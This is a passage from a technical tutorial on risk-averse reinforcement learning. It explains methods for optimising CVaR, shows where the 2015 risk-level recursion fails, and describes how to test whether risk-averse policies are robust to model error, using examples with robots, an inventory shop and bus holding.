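| Sure 4 | Gamble | 4 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 4.4 |
| Gamble | Sure 4 | 6 |

The best plan gambles only after a first reward of 0. An agent that sees only the current state must act the same way after either first reward, so its CVaR can't exceed 4.4. Choosing between the two actions at random doesn't help, because a mixture of two plans never has a higher CVaR than the better one. The agent therefore needs some information about the past. Researchers have tried giving it the reward so far or a risk level that changes during the episode.

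### Tracking the reward so far

The first method starts from the threshold formula for CVaR. Once the threshold $w$ is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall of the return below $w$, and an expectation does have a Bellman equation. Let $c$ be the threshold minus the reward earned so far, and let $U_t(s,c)$ be the lowest expected final shortfall from state $s$. In an episode of $H$ steps without discounting,

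$$U_H(s,c)=(c)^+,\qquad U_t(s,c)=\min_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[U_{t+1}(s',\,c-r)\big],$$

and the best CVaR is

$$\max_w\Big\{\,w-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,U_0(s_0,w)\Big\}.$$

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that a policy based on the state and the running total is enough to maximise CVaR. The method is sound because the designer maximises over both the policy and the threshold, and the order of the two maximisations does not matter.

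When $w=10$ in the example, the agent gambles after a first reward of 0, because the sure payment leaves a shortfall of 6 and the gamble leaves an expected shortfall of $0.4\times 10=4$. After a first reward of 6, the agent takes the sure payment because it leaves no shortfall. The table repeats this calculation for every possible return and shows the resulting score at three risk levels.

| Threshold $w$ | Lowest expected shortfall | Score at 0.25 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 1 |
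|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 16 | 7 | −12 | 2 | 9 |

The highest score in each column is the best CVaR at that level. At level 0.5, a local search over thresholds could stop too early, because the score stays at 4 from $w=4$ to about 6.7 before rising to 6. Trying every possible return as a threshold avoids this, because the best threshold for any policy is a quantile of its return.

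The recursion for $U$ doesn't contain $\alpha$, so a designer who has solved it for all thresholds only needs to repeat the last maximisation for each new risk level. Godbout and Durand, however, describe this approach as limited to one risk level at a time.

The main objection to this method is the amount of computation it needs. Several papers have dismissed it as inefficient because the running total can take a huge number of values. How serious this is depends on the rewards. The warehouse robot that earns 1 for each of up to 200 clean steps has only 201 possible totals. When rewards are less regular, the designer can round each one down to a multiple of some small $\delta$. This lowers the return of an $H$-step episode by at most $H\delta$, so the resulting policy's CVaR is within $H\delta$ of the best possible, and the computed CVaR is a lower bound on the policy's true CVaR.

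### Tracking a risk level instead

Chow and colleagues took the other route in 2015, and it grew out of the robust reading of CVaR. The extra variable is the adversary's risk level $y$, which stands for a remaining budget of $1/y$. When the adversary multiplies the probability of a next state by $\xi(s')$, the level there becomes $y\,\xi(s')$. For a fixed policy, CVaR therefore splits into CVaRs at the next states, each with its own level. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had proved this decomposition, and Chow and colleagues turned it into a recursion for the best policy by adding a maximum over actions:

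$$V(s,y)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s',\,y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big].$$

The factors $\xi$ lie between 0 and $1/y$ and average 1 under the nominal model. During a real episode the agent updates $y$ in the same way, starting from $\alpha$.

This approach is attractive because $y$ always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the scale of the rewards. A single calculation would also seem to give the best policy for every starting level.

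Since $y$ is continuous, the algorithm computes $V$ at a finite grid of levels and interpolates between them. It interpolates $y\,V(s,y)$ rather than $V$ itself. For a fixed policy, this product is the contribution of the worst fraction $y$ of episodes to the mean, and when the return has finitely many values it consists of straight lines. For the return in the first section that is 0, 4 or 10, it is zero up to $y=0.05$, rises with slope 4 to 0.6 at $y=0.2$, and then rises with slope 10 to the mean of 8.6 at $y=1$. Between grid levels $y_i$ and $y_{i+1}$, the algorithm uses

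$$\mathcal{I}_s[V](y)=y_iV(s,y_i)+\frac{y-y_i}{y_{i+1}-y_i}\Big(y_{i+1}V(s,y_{i+1})-y_iV(s,y_i)\Big)$$

and replaces $\xi(s')\,V(s',y\,\xi(s'))$ in the recursion with $\mathcal{I}_{s'}[V](y\,\xi(s'))/y$. The inner minimisation is then a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

Chow and colleagues space the positive levels so that each is a fixed multiple of the one before, and they bound the interpolation error by a quantity that vanishes as the grid becomes finer. Their algorithm took about two hours on a map with 3,312 positions, using 21 levels. They call the interpolated value a conservative estimate, but by their own bound it lies below the true optimal cost, so it is optimistic. In terms of rewards, $y\,V$ curves upwards, so a straight line between two of its points lies above it.

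If interpolation were the only error, a finer grid would remove it.

### Why the answer can be wrong

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the dynamic programming decomposition of CVaR is correct for a fixed policy but can fail when the designer optimises over policies.

The true problem has the designer choose a policy first and the adversary then choose the worst reweighting. The recursion reverses this order. It picks the agent's action at the next state separately for each level $y$, after the adversary has set that level, so the agent can respond to the adversary's choice. Writing $\zeta$ for the adversary's choice and $J(\pi,\zeta)$ for the resulting value,

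$$\max_\pi\min_\zeta J(\pi,\zeta)\;\le\;\min_\zeta\max_\pi J(\pi,\zeta).$$

Chow and colleagues treat the two sides as equal. Hau and colleagues' counterexample has a single decision. An episode starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. State $s_2$ gives a reward of 10. In $s_1$ the agent can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives $-50$ with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The risk level is 0.5.

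The adversary can at most double the probability of either start, so it can give $s_1$ any probability $\zeta$ from 0 to 1. The agent then arrives in $s_1$ with risk level $0.5\times\zeta/0.5=\zeta$. For example, if $\zeta=0.4$, the gamble's CVaR at level 0.4 is −50, so the value of gambling is $0.4\times(-50)+0.6\times 10=-14$.

| Probability $\zeta$ of $s_1$ | Gamble | Sure 0 | Better of the two |
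|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest over all $\zeta$ | −14 | 0 | 4 |

Committing to the gamble gives a CVaR of −14 and committing to the sure payment gives 0, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. The recursion, however, returns 4, the lowest value in the last column.

This calculation used the exact recursion with no grid at all. Refining the grid brings the algorithm's output closer to 4, not to 0.

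For either action, some model that makes no trajectory more than twice as likely has a mean return below 4, so the 4 is not a robustness guarantee. With the sure payment, the mean is 0 under a model in which every episode starts in $s_1$. With the gamble, the mean is −14 under a permitted model. The duality still holds, because the CVaR of each fixed policy equals its worst-case mean over $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$. The error comes from treating the recursion's value as the CVaR of a policy whose CVaR is lower.

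In this example the two actions tie at the level where the recursion settles, so the agent might still pick the right one. A second example from the same paper removes that chance. The start is again $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, $s_2$ now pays 200, and $s_1$ offers three actions:

- a sure 0
- a small gamble that loses 100 or pays 400 with equal probability
- a large gamble that loses 600 with probability 0.25 and pays 600 otherwise (payoffs that reproduce the published results for this action).

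At level 0.5 the small gamble is best, with a CVaR of 50, while the other two actions have a CVaR of 0. In the recursion, however, the sure payment is best in $s_1$ at levels below 0.5 and the large gamble is best at levels above it, so it never chooses the small gamble. The recursion computes a CVaR of 100 but returns a policy that achieves 0. Hau and colleagues show that larger payoffs make the loss arbitrarily large and that such failures can occur at any level strictly between 0 and 1.

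Several later algorithms built on the 2015 recursion, including the Bayes-adaptive method in Rigter's thesis and a motion planner for automated vehicles. Their output is still useful because it bounds the best achievable CVaR. The recursion's value is an upper bound, and the true CVaR of any policy is a lower bound, which the designer can find by simulating the policy under the nominal model. In the last example the bounds are 0 and 100, so the designer knows that the policy may be far from the best.

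Changing the risk level during an episode works for some other risk measures but not all. A similar recursion for EVaR, which Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai proposed in 2022, is wrong even for a fixed policy. If an episode has a return of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the recursion gives a value of 1/3 at level 0.75, but the EVaR is about 0.14. For the value at risk, the corresponding recursion finds the best policy. Its risk levels come from a maximisation, which can be swapped with the maximisation over policies without changing the result.

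### The evaluation gap

Hau and colleagues established that the recursion fails, and Godbout and Durand investigated why. They consider policies that choose actions from the state and the current risk level, and define a policy's evaluation gap as the value the recursion assigns to it minus its true CVaR. The gap is never negative, so any error in the recursion's value is an overestimate.

The second example shows how a gap arises. The recursion's policy takes the sure 0 in $s_1$ when the level is at most 0.5 and the large gamble when it is higher. In the recursion, the adversary leaves both starts at probability one half, because making $s_1$ more likely would raise the level there above 0.5 and the agent would switch to the large gamble, which has a mean of 300. But in a real episode the level on reaching $s_1$ is always 0.5, so the agent always takes the sure 0. The worst reweighting for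 this behaviour makes $s_1$ certain, which lowers the mean to 0.

Godbout and Durand turn this into a test. Take the reweighting of trajectories that gives the policy's true CVaR, and try to assign a risk level to every point of every trajectory so that three conditions hold:

- The level starts at $\alpha$ and ends at $\alpha$ times the trajectory's factor.
- At each step, the average of the next levels under the nominal model equals the current level.
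- At each assigned level, the policy chooses the action that the trajectory contains.

The gap is zero exactly when some worst-case reweighting allows such an assignment. In the example, the worst reweighting doubles the probability of the trajectory through $s_1$, so the first two conditions require a level of 1 there. The third requires a level of at most 0.5, because the policy takes the sure payment only at those levels, so no assignment satisfies all three conditions.

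The third condition always holds for a policy that ignores the risk level, so the recursion evaluates such policies correctly. It also correctly evaluates some policies that use the level. One of these takes the small gamble at levels of 0.5 and above and the sure payment at lower levels. Its true CVaR is 50, which is optimal, and the recursion also computes 50. However, the recursion selects a different policy, which it incorrectly values at 100.

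A better algorithm might avoid policies with a gap, but it still couldn't deliver one policy for every starting level. The same example proves this:

| Starting level | CVaR, sure 0 | CVaR, small gamble | CVaR, large gamble | Level on reaching $s_1$ with the best action | Best threshold $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −100 | −200 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 67 | 100 | 133 | 0.5 | 600 |

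Each starting level has a different best action, yet in all three cases the agent arrives in $s_1$ with a level of 0.5. A policy that depends only on the state and that level has to choose the same action every time, so it is wrong for at least two of the three. The last column shows that the first method avoids this problem, because its threshold differs across the three cases.

Godbout and Durand (2025, revised 2026) advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. They still see promise in the risk-level approach because its extra variable is bounded. It remains open whether every history-dependent policy has a risk-level version without a gap, and whether anyone can detect a gap without first computing the true CVaR.

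### Comparison with robust value iteration

The recursion for robust MDPs with rectangular sets also alternates a maximum and a minimum, but in that case it is correct. Robust value iteration starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly applies the one-step equation given earlier, with the next state's value multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. The inner minimization is often easy. For example, if the adversary may multiply each probability by at most a fixed factor, it assigns as much probability as allowed to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, and so on, as in the earlier CVaR calculations.

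With a rectangular set, the adversary's options at the next state don't depend on its earlier choices. The next state has one value and one best action, so the agent would gain nothing from seeing the adversary's choice. In the risk-level recursion, the best action at the next state can change with the level the adversary has just set, so seeing that level helps the agent.

Each sweep of robust value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.95$, less than 0.004 per cent of the initial error remains after 200 sweeps. Chow and colleagues give a valid proof that their recursion converges in the same way. But the proof shows only that the recursion converges to a single answer, not that the answer is correct. In the first counterexample, it converges to 4.

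| Method | Added to the state | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | Threshold minus reward so far | The best CVaR, apart from rounding |
| 2015 recursion | Risk level | An upper bound on the best CVaR |
| Robust value iteration | Nothing | The best worst-case mean over the rectangular set |

Robust value iteration is the easiest of the three methods to run, but a designer who uses it to approximate static CVaR is optimising a nested risk measure instead.

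### Learning from sampled episodes

All three methods need a model and a manageable number of states. For larger problems, researchers use episodes the agent has played to directly adjust the parameters $\varphi$ of a policy, which is often a neural network. Chow and colleagues cite two such methods from 2014 and 2015 and note that this approach reaches a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

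The direction of improvement, called the policy gradient, also follows from the threshold formula. At the best threshold $w$, a small change in $w$ has no first-order effect, so the designer can treat $w$ as fixed. When the return has a continuous distribution, this gives

$$\nabla_\varphi\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)\;=\;-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(w-R)^+\sum_t\nabla_\varphi\log\pi_\varphi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

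where $w$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return. The transition probabilities don't appear because the policy can't change them. Each update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely, in proportion to how far the return fell below the threshold.

Episodes above the threshold don't affect the update, so at $\alpha=0.05$ only about 50 episodes in a batch of 1,000 do. The designer also has to estimate $w$ from these same few tail episodes.

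Sometimes no episode contributes to the gradient estimate. Suppose an agent gets a return of 0 in 30 per cent of episodes and 10 in the rest, and the designer sets $\alpha=0.1$. The threshold is 0 and no return falls below it, so the estimated gradient is zero and the agent gets no credit for successes that could help it fail less often. Reducing failures to 15 per cent would be progress, but the CVaR would stay at 0 until failures dropped below 10 per cent.

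A designer can avoid this by starting with a mild level and lowering it during training. At $\alpha=0.5$ the same agent has a CVaR of 4, which improves whenever the agent fails less often.

A designer who controls the simulator can use episodes more efficiently by oversampling bad conditions. Suppose strong wind affects 5 per cent of a drone's flights and causes most of its worst returns. The designer can simulate wind in half of the flights, then weight each windy flight by $0.05/0.5=0.1$ and each calm one by $0.95/0.5=1.9$. The weighted averages still estimate expectations under the nominal distribution, but a batch of 1,000 flights contains about 500 windy ones instead of 50.

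These methods can't find an optimal policy if the network's input lacks information that the policy needs. In the example with a first reward of 0 or 6, a network whose input is only the current state can reach a CVaR of at most 4.4, however long it trains. If the input also includes the reward so far, the network can reach the optimum of 6.

### Acting greedily on a learned distribution

A distributional reinforcement learning agent can choose the action whose learned return distribution has the highest CVaR. This rule is simple to add to an existing agent, but it doesn't maximise static CVaR, even when the learned distributions are exact.

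In the same example, at level 0.5, the sure payment has a CVaR of 4 and the gamble has a CVaR of 2. The greedy agent therefore takes the sure 4 whichever first reward it received. Its static CVaR is 4, compared with the optimum of 6 and 4.4 for an agent that always gambles. The greedy rule applies level 0.5 again to the rest of the episode and ignores what the agent has already earned.

The greedy rule also does not maximise nested CVaR. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 3 and ten fair coin tosses that pay 1 for each head. At level 0.5, a greedy agent values the tosses at 3.77 and takes them. Under nested CVaR the tosses are worth 0, so the sure 3 is the better choice. The greedy rule applies a static measure to the future but makes a fresh decision at every step, so it is not guaranteed in general to improve either objective.

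A small change brings the rule back to the sound method. The agent carries the remaining target $c$, which is the threshold minus the reward so far, and picks the action with the lowest expected shortfall:

$$\min_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[(c-Z(s,c,a))^+\big],$$

where $Z(s,c,a)$ is the future return after action $a$. With a threshold of 10, the agent gambles after a first reward of 0 and takes the sure 4 after a first reward of 6, which is the optimal plan. The learned distribution has to take $c$ as an input, because the agent's later actions depend on it.

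Even then, the rule is only as good as the distribution it uses, and Prasad found that such distributions often show risks that don't exist. As with nested risk, a designer can guard against this by simulating several candidate policies and keeping the one with the highest static CVaR.

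## Testing whether a risk-averse policy is robust

To find out how a policy performs when its model is wrong, a designer has to train it on one model and run it on another. Simulating policies under the nominal model only shows which has the highest CVaR if that model is correct.

### The 2015 grid world

Chow and colleagues included such a test in their 2015 paper. A vehicle crosses a 64-by-53 grid with obstacles in 80 cells. Each move costs 1, and 5 per cent of moves go to a random neighbouring cell. Hitting an obstacle costs 40 and ends the run. Later costs are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per move.

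Chow and colleagues trained one policy to minimise the mean cost and another to optimise CVaR at level 0.11, both on the original map. They then made 20 altered maps, moving each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, and ran each policy 20 times on each map.

| Policy | Failures in 400 runs | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Over 120 | 18.137 |
| CVaR at 0.11 | 5 | 18.878 |

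The difference in failures is large. The difference in average cost looks small because discounting compresses it. A run of $T$ moves has a discounted cost of $20(1-0.95^T)$, so the difference between the two averages corresponds to about ten extra moves, which makes the CVaR route about a fifth longer.

Discounting also makes the risk-neutral policy more willing to risk collisions. By the same formula, the total cost of colliding halfway along the shorter route is only about 8 higher than that of completing it. An agent that minimises the mean cost would therefore accept a 9 per cent chance of such a collision to save ten moves. A risk-neutral planner with a larger collision penalty, or one that treated every cell next to an obstacle as blocked, might have matched the CVaR policy. Chow and colleagues kept the penalty moderate partly because a larger one requires more computation.

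The altered maps also fall outside the theorem that the experiment accompanies, which covers only reweighted transitions. Moving an obstacle changes the cost of entering a cell and makes runs end where they never would under the nominal model. The CVaR policy probably succeeded because it kept its distance from obstacles to allow for random moves. No obstacle moved more than one cell, so the same distance protected it on the altered maps.

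Chow and colleagues didn't compare their CVaR policy with a robust-MDP baseline, so the result can't show whether CVaR does better or worse than planning for misplaced obstacles directly. The value iteration they used to compute the policy can also return a suboptimal one, so the best CVaR policy may have a different failure count. The experiment does show that a risk-averse policy can withstand an error its guarantee doesn't cover.

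### Walking robots on unfamiliar ground

A more recent experiment varies the risk level as well as the environment. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) trained four-legged robots on flat ground in simulation. It maximised the mean return subject to a lower bound on the CVaR of the return, and raised the bound as the robot improved. It compared training at five risk levels $\alpha$ with PPO, a standard method that maximises the mean return.

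They then tested the policies in eight altered simulations:

| Change | Which policy did best |
|---|---|
| Drifting noise in velocity readings, delayed commands, rough ground, random pushes | Smaller $\alpha$ gave better results |
| Altered friction, outdated observations | $\alpha=0.25$ |
| Altered motor gain, a 20-degree slope | PPO |

According to the abstract, the risk-aware policy achieves nearly twice the mean and tail performance of other baselines in unseen environments. The detailed results support this for $\alpha=0.05$ against PPO in two of the eight settings, drifting noise and delayed commands.

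The drifting noise and outdated observations affect what the robot sees, not how its body responds to an action. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) explains why success on such tests doesn't show that a policy is robust to a wrong transition model. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state and chooses its action before the altered transition occurs, so a policy that reacts smoothly to distorted readings may have no protection against altered dynamics.

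Zeng and Dixit also ran three of the policies on a real robot, with 15 trials of each policy on each terrain. The table gives the success rate, with the reward per second in brackets.

| Terrain | $\alpha=0.05$ | $\alpha=0.25$ | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% (1.05) | 100% (1.31) | 100% (1.35) |
| Ramp | 55% (0.95) | 70% (1.32) | 30% (1.18) |
| Turf over hidden cones | 85% (1.01) | 60% (1.14) | 55% (1.09) |

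Both CVaR policies succeeded more often than PPO on the unfamiliar terrains, although the 15-point gap between them on the ramp amounts to about two of the 15 trials. The most cautious policy earned 22 per cent less reward per second than PPO on flat ground and failed to climb the ramp in 30 per cent of trials. When Zeng and Dixit commanded full speed, it sometimes didn't advance at all on the ramp or with a foot caught in a cone. A robot that barely moves is less likely to fall, so a success rate based on staying upright can favour a policy that is too cautious to do the task.

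One remedy is to choose the CVaR level $\alpha$ after deployment. A program tries the policies in turn and selects the one with the highest observed return more and more often. On flat ground and the ramp, it settled on the policy with the highest return within about two minutes. On the turf, it ruled out $\alpha=0.05$, the policy that had succeeded most often, because it had the lowest return. The need for such a program is evidence against treating one CVaR level as general protection from model error.

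### Comparisons with robust training

Zeng and Dixit's altered simulations didn't include a policy trained for the worst case. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to a direct comparison, using five simulated tasks with a safety constraint. Its method trains in a single environment but applies risk aversion to uncertainty about the transition model. The alternatives included domain randomisation, which trains the agent in simulators with randomly varied parameters, and adversarial training, in which the worst available action sometimes replaces the agent's own.

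Under disturbances at test time, the risk-averse method met the safety constraint at least as well as domain randomisation in four of the five tasks. Domain randomisation earned the highest average reward when its range included the test disturbances, but offered little benefit otherwise. Adversarial training was robustly safe in the two tasks with a four-legged robot, while the risk-averse method was safer in the other three. On average, the two methods were similarly safe. These results support caution about model error, but they don't show whether optimising the CVaR of the return under a single model would have worked as well.

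*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* starts from CVaR of the return and trains the agent on simulated trajectories that a generative model steers towards low returns. It reports consistently better results than leading robust methods when physical parameters change. The method approximates CVaR's cutoff with weights proportional to $e^{-cR}$, which for a fixed $c$ are the weights of the entropic risk measure's worst model. The paper describes how to tune the steering so that the weights stay within CVaR's limit of $1/\alpha$, but they generally differ from the weights of CVaR's worst case. It also describes some generated trajectories as coming from unexplored regions, which can help with errors that the nominal model gives little or no probability. Good performance therefore supports this training method more directly than it supports the CVaR equality.

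### One shop, three policies

Han and colleagues tested both risk-averse and robust methods under changed probabilities, but did not compare them with each other. They compared KL- and Wasserstein-robust policies with risk-neutral ones, and their own risk-averse policies with those from another nested-CVaR method. However, the optimal policies for their inventory problem are simple enough that risk-averse and robust ones can be compared by direct calculation.

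The shop's costs are the same as before, and in the nominal model every demand from 0 to 10 is equally likely. Han and colleagues varied this distribution by making the probability of demand $i$ proportional to $e^{\theta(i-5)}$, with whole-number values of $\theta$ from −5 to 5. The table gives the average cost per period (lower is better) of the published policies at $\theta=-1$, 0 and 1, and adds milder changes of $\theta=\pm0.2$.

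| Average demand | Mean: at 2 or below, order up to 8 | Nested CVaR at 0.5: at 4 or below, order up to 8 | KL-robust: at 4 or below, order up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.43 | 6.49 | 6.07 |
| 3.1 | 5.53 | 6.11 | 5.89 |
| 5.0 (nominal) | 5.76 | 5.87 | 5.94 |
| 6.9 | 5.87 | 5.64 | 6.21 |
| 9.4 | 6.11 | 6.07 | 7.92 |

The CVaR policy reorders sooner because shortages cause the worst outcomes under the nominal model. Reordering sooner helps when demand is higher than expected, since shortages then become more frequent. When demand is lower than expected, it leaves the shop paying for stock it doesn't sell. If a test changes demand in only one direction, that direction determines whether the CVaR policy looks robust or harmful.

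The risk-neutral policy has the lowest worst-case cost of the three, both across all five rows and across the middle three alone. The KL-robust policy is never the best. It guards against an adversary that can choose a different demand distribution at each stock level, while these tests use one altered distribution throughout. Han and colleagues also observe that a policy that is optimal for the training environment can be the more robust choice when the designer doesn't know how large the change will be. A policy with a valid worst-case guarantee can still do worse than a risk-neutral one under a particular shift.

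### Taking a robust method apart

When a method combines several kinds of caution, good results don't show which one helped. The RE-SAC study shows how misleading a comparison can be. Its agent controls buses in a simulated city corridor where passenger arrivals and travel speeds are random. It decides how long to hold each bus at a stop so that buses don't bunch together.

RE-SAC trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and penalises disagreement between them. It also includes a term based on the size of the networks' weights, which is motivated by the worst case over nearby transition models. If the value function isn't steep, a small change in the next state can't lower the value much. The derivation subtracts a penalty for steepness, but the bus version adds the weight term as a bonus.

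In the original experiments, Zhang and colleagues obtained these average rewards over the last 100 training episodes, using three random seeds:

| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full method, ten networks | −435,000 |
| Without the weight term and a term that keeps actions close to recorded ones | −926,000 |
| Without the disagreement penalties and the term for recorded actions | −519,000 |
| Simple control with two networks | −504,000 |

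The large difference in the second row can't be attributed to the weight term alone, because that version also lacks another term. Zhang and colleagues later corrected how the learning signal passed through the network and ran a matched comparison that removed only the weight term. The full method did worse than the version without the term in all three seeds, by an average of about 262,000. The standard error was about 174,000, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but the comparison gives no evidence that the term helps.

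In another matched test, the agent learned from the mean of the ten value estimates instead of the lowest. Late-training reward was about 24,000 higher (standard error 900), so less pessimism improved performance in a very noisy environment.

None of these bus experiments tests a wrong model, because training and evaluation use the same simulator. The study's tests on simulated walking robots vary the physics. In one, gravity changes every 20,000 steps during training, so the agents prepare for a range of conditions instead of facing an unexpected one. The weight term was also switched off in that test. On the four-legged robot, RE-SAC had the highest average over the worst quarter of gravity settings, 1,208 against 1,093 for SAC, the standard algorithm it builds on.

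A broader set of tests varied body mass, inertia and joint damping across four robots. RE-SAC's average rank among four methods was 2.67, worse than SAC (2.42) and BAC (1.83). Neither set of tests included a robust-MDP baseline. Together, the two sets show that an ensemble can help in particular environments, but they give no reason to expect it to help generally.

### A procedure for judging the claim

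A designer can avoid most of these problems by deciding in advance which results would count against a claim of robustness. The test needs a risk-averse policy and a risk-neutral policy, both trained on the same stated nominal model, and a set of altered models not used to train either policy.

1. **Change the odds of things the model already includes.** Suppose 5 per cent of a drone's nominal flights are windy. At $\alpha=0.1$, the designer can test it with wind on half of all flights, since this makes no trajectory more than ten times as likely. The mean return should be at least the nominal CVaR. If it is lower by more than sampling error, the designer has overestimated the CVaR or tested a randomised policy, to which the guarantee need not apply. If the risk-neutral policy does equally well, the test gives no evidence that risk aversion helped.

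2. **Add something the model rules out.** This could be an obstacle in a new place or a motor failure absent from the simulator. CVaR offers no general guarantee here, so the result depends on whether the policy's precautions happen to suit the new problem. If its advantage over the risk-neutral policy disappears, the designer should limit the claim to changes in the odds of known events.

3. **Keep each error fixed over many episodes.** The designer should choose an altered value, such as a higher slip probability, hold it constant for a batch of episodes and calculate the mean for that batch. Repeating this with other values shows which model is worst. A second test should draw a new value for every episode. If the policy does well only in the second test, it tolerates varying conditions but not a persistent mistake. The number of models matters more than the number of runs: a policy that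 passes on 20 randomly chosen models could still fail on up to 14 per cent of such models, at 95 per cent confidence.

4. **Vary $\alpha$.** The sweep should run from 1, which is risk-neutral, down to the most cautious level the designer would use. If results under the altered models don't change with $\alpha$, something else in the training explains the robustness. If the best level differs from one alteration to the next, as it did for the walking robots, no single level supports a general claim. The designer should choose $\alpha$ on one group of altered models and report results on another, because picking the best level after the final test makes the policy look better than it is.

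5. **Include a robust policy and a merely cautious one.** For the robust policy, the designer should build the ambiguity set from the data or from known tolerances, without looking at the test results. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) warns that adversarial training is often unstable and gives only narrow local robustness, so beating one badly trained adversarial agent proves little. In a small problem, a rectangular set with an exact solution makes a better baseline. The cautious policy can be a risk-neutral one with a larger crash penalty, a lower speed limit or wider clearance, adjusted to have the same nominal mean as the CVaR policy. If it does as well under the altered models, CVaR has no special advantage. If the robust policy does better at the same nominal mean, risk aversion is a poor substitute for modelling the error.

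6. **Report the loss when the nominal model is right.** This should include failed and unfinished runs, since an average over successful runs can hide them. Let $\ell$ be the loss in mean return under the nominal model and $g$ the gain under an altered one. If these are the only two possibilities, the cautious policy has the higher overall mean when the altered model has a probability above

$$\frac{\ell}{\ell+g}.$$

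In the shop, the CVaR policy costs about 0.12 more per period under the nominal model and saves about 0.24 when average demand is 6.9. Switching to it lowers the expected cost only if the probability of that higher demand is above about one third. If average demand could also fall to 3.1, where the CVaR policy costs 0.58 more, that probability would have to be higher. A designer who thinks the higher demand is unlikely would need another reason to accept the extra cost, such as the harm a single bad period would do.
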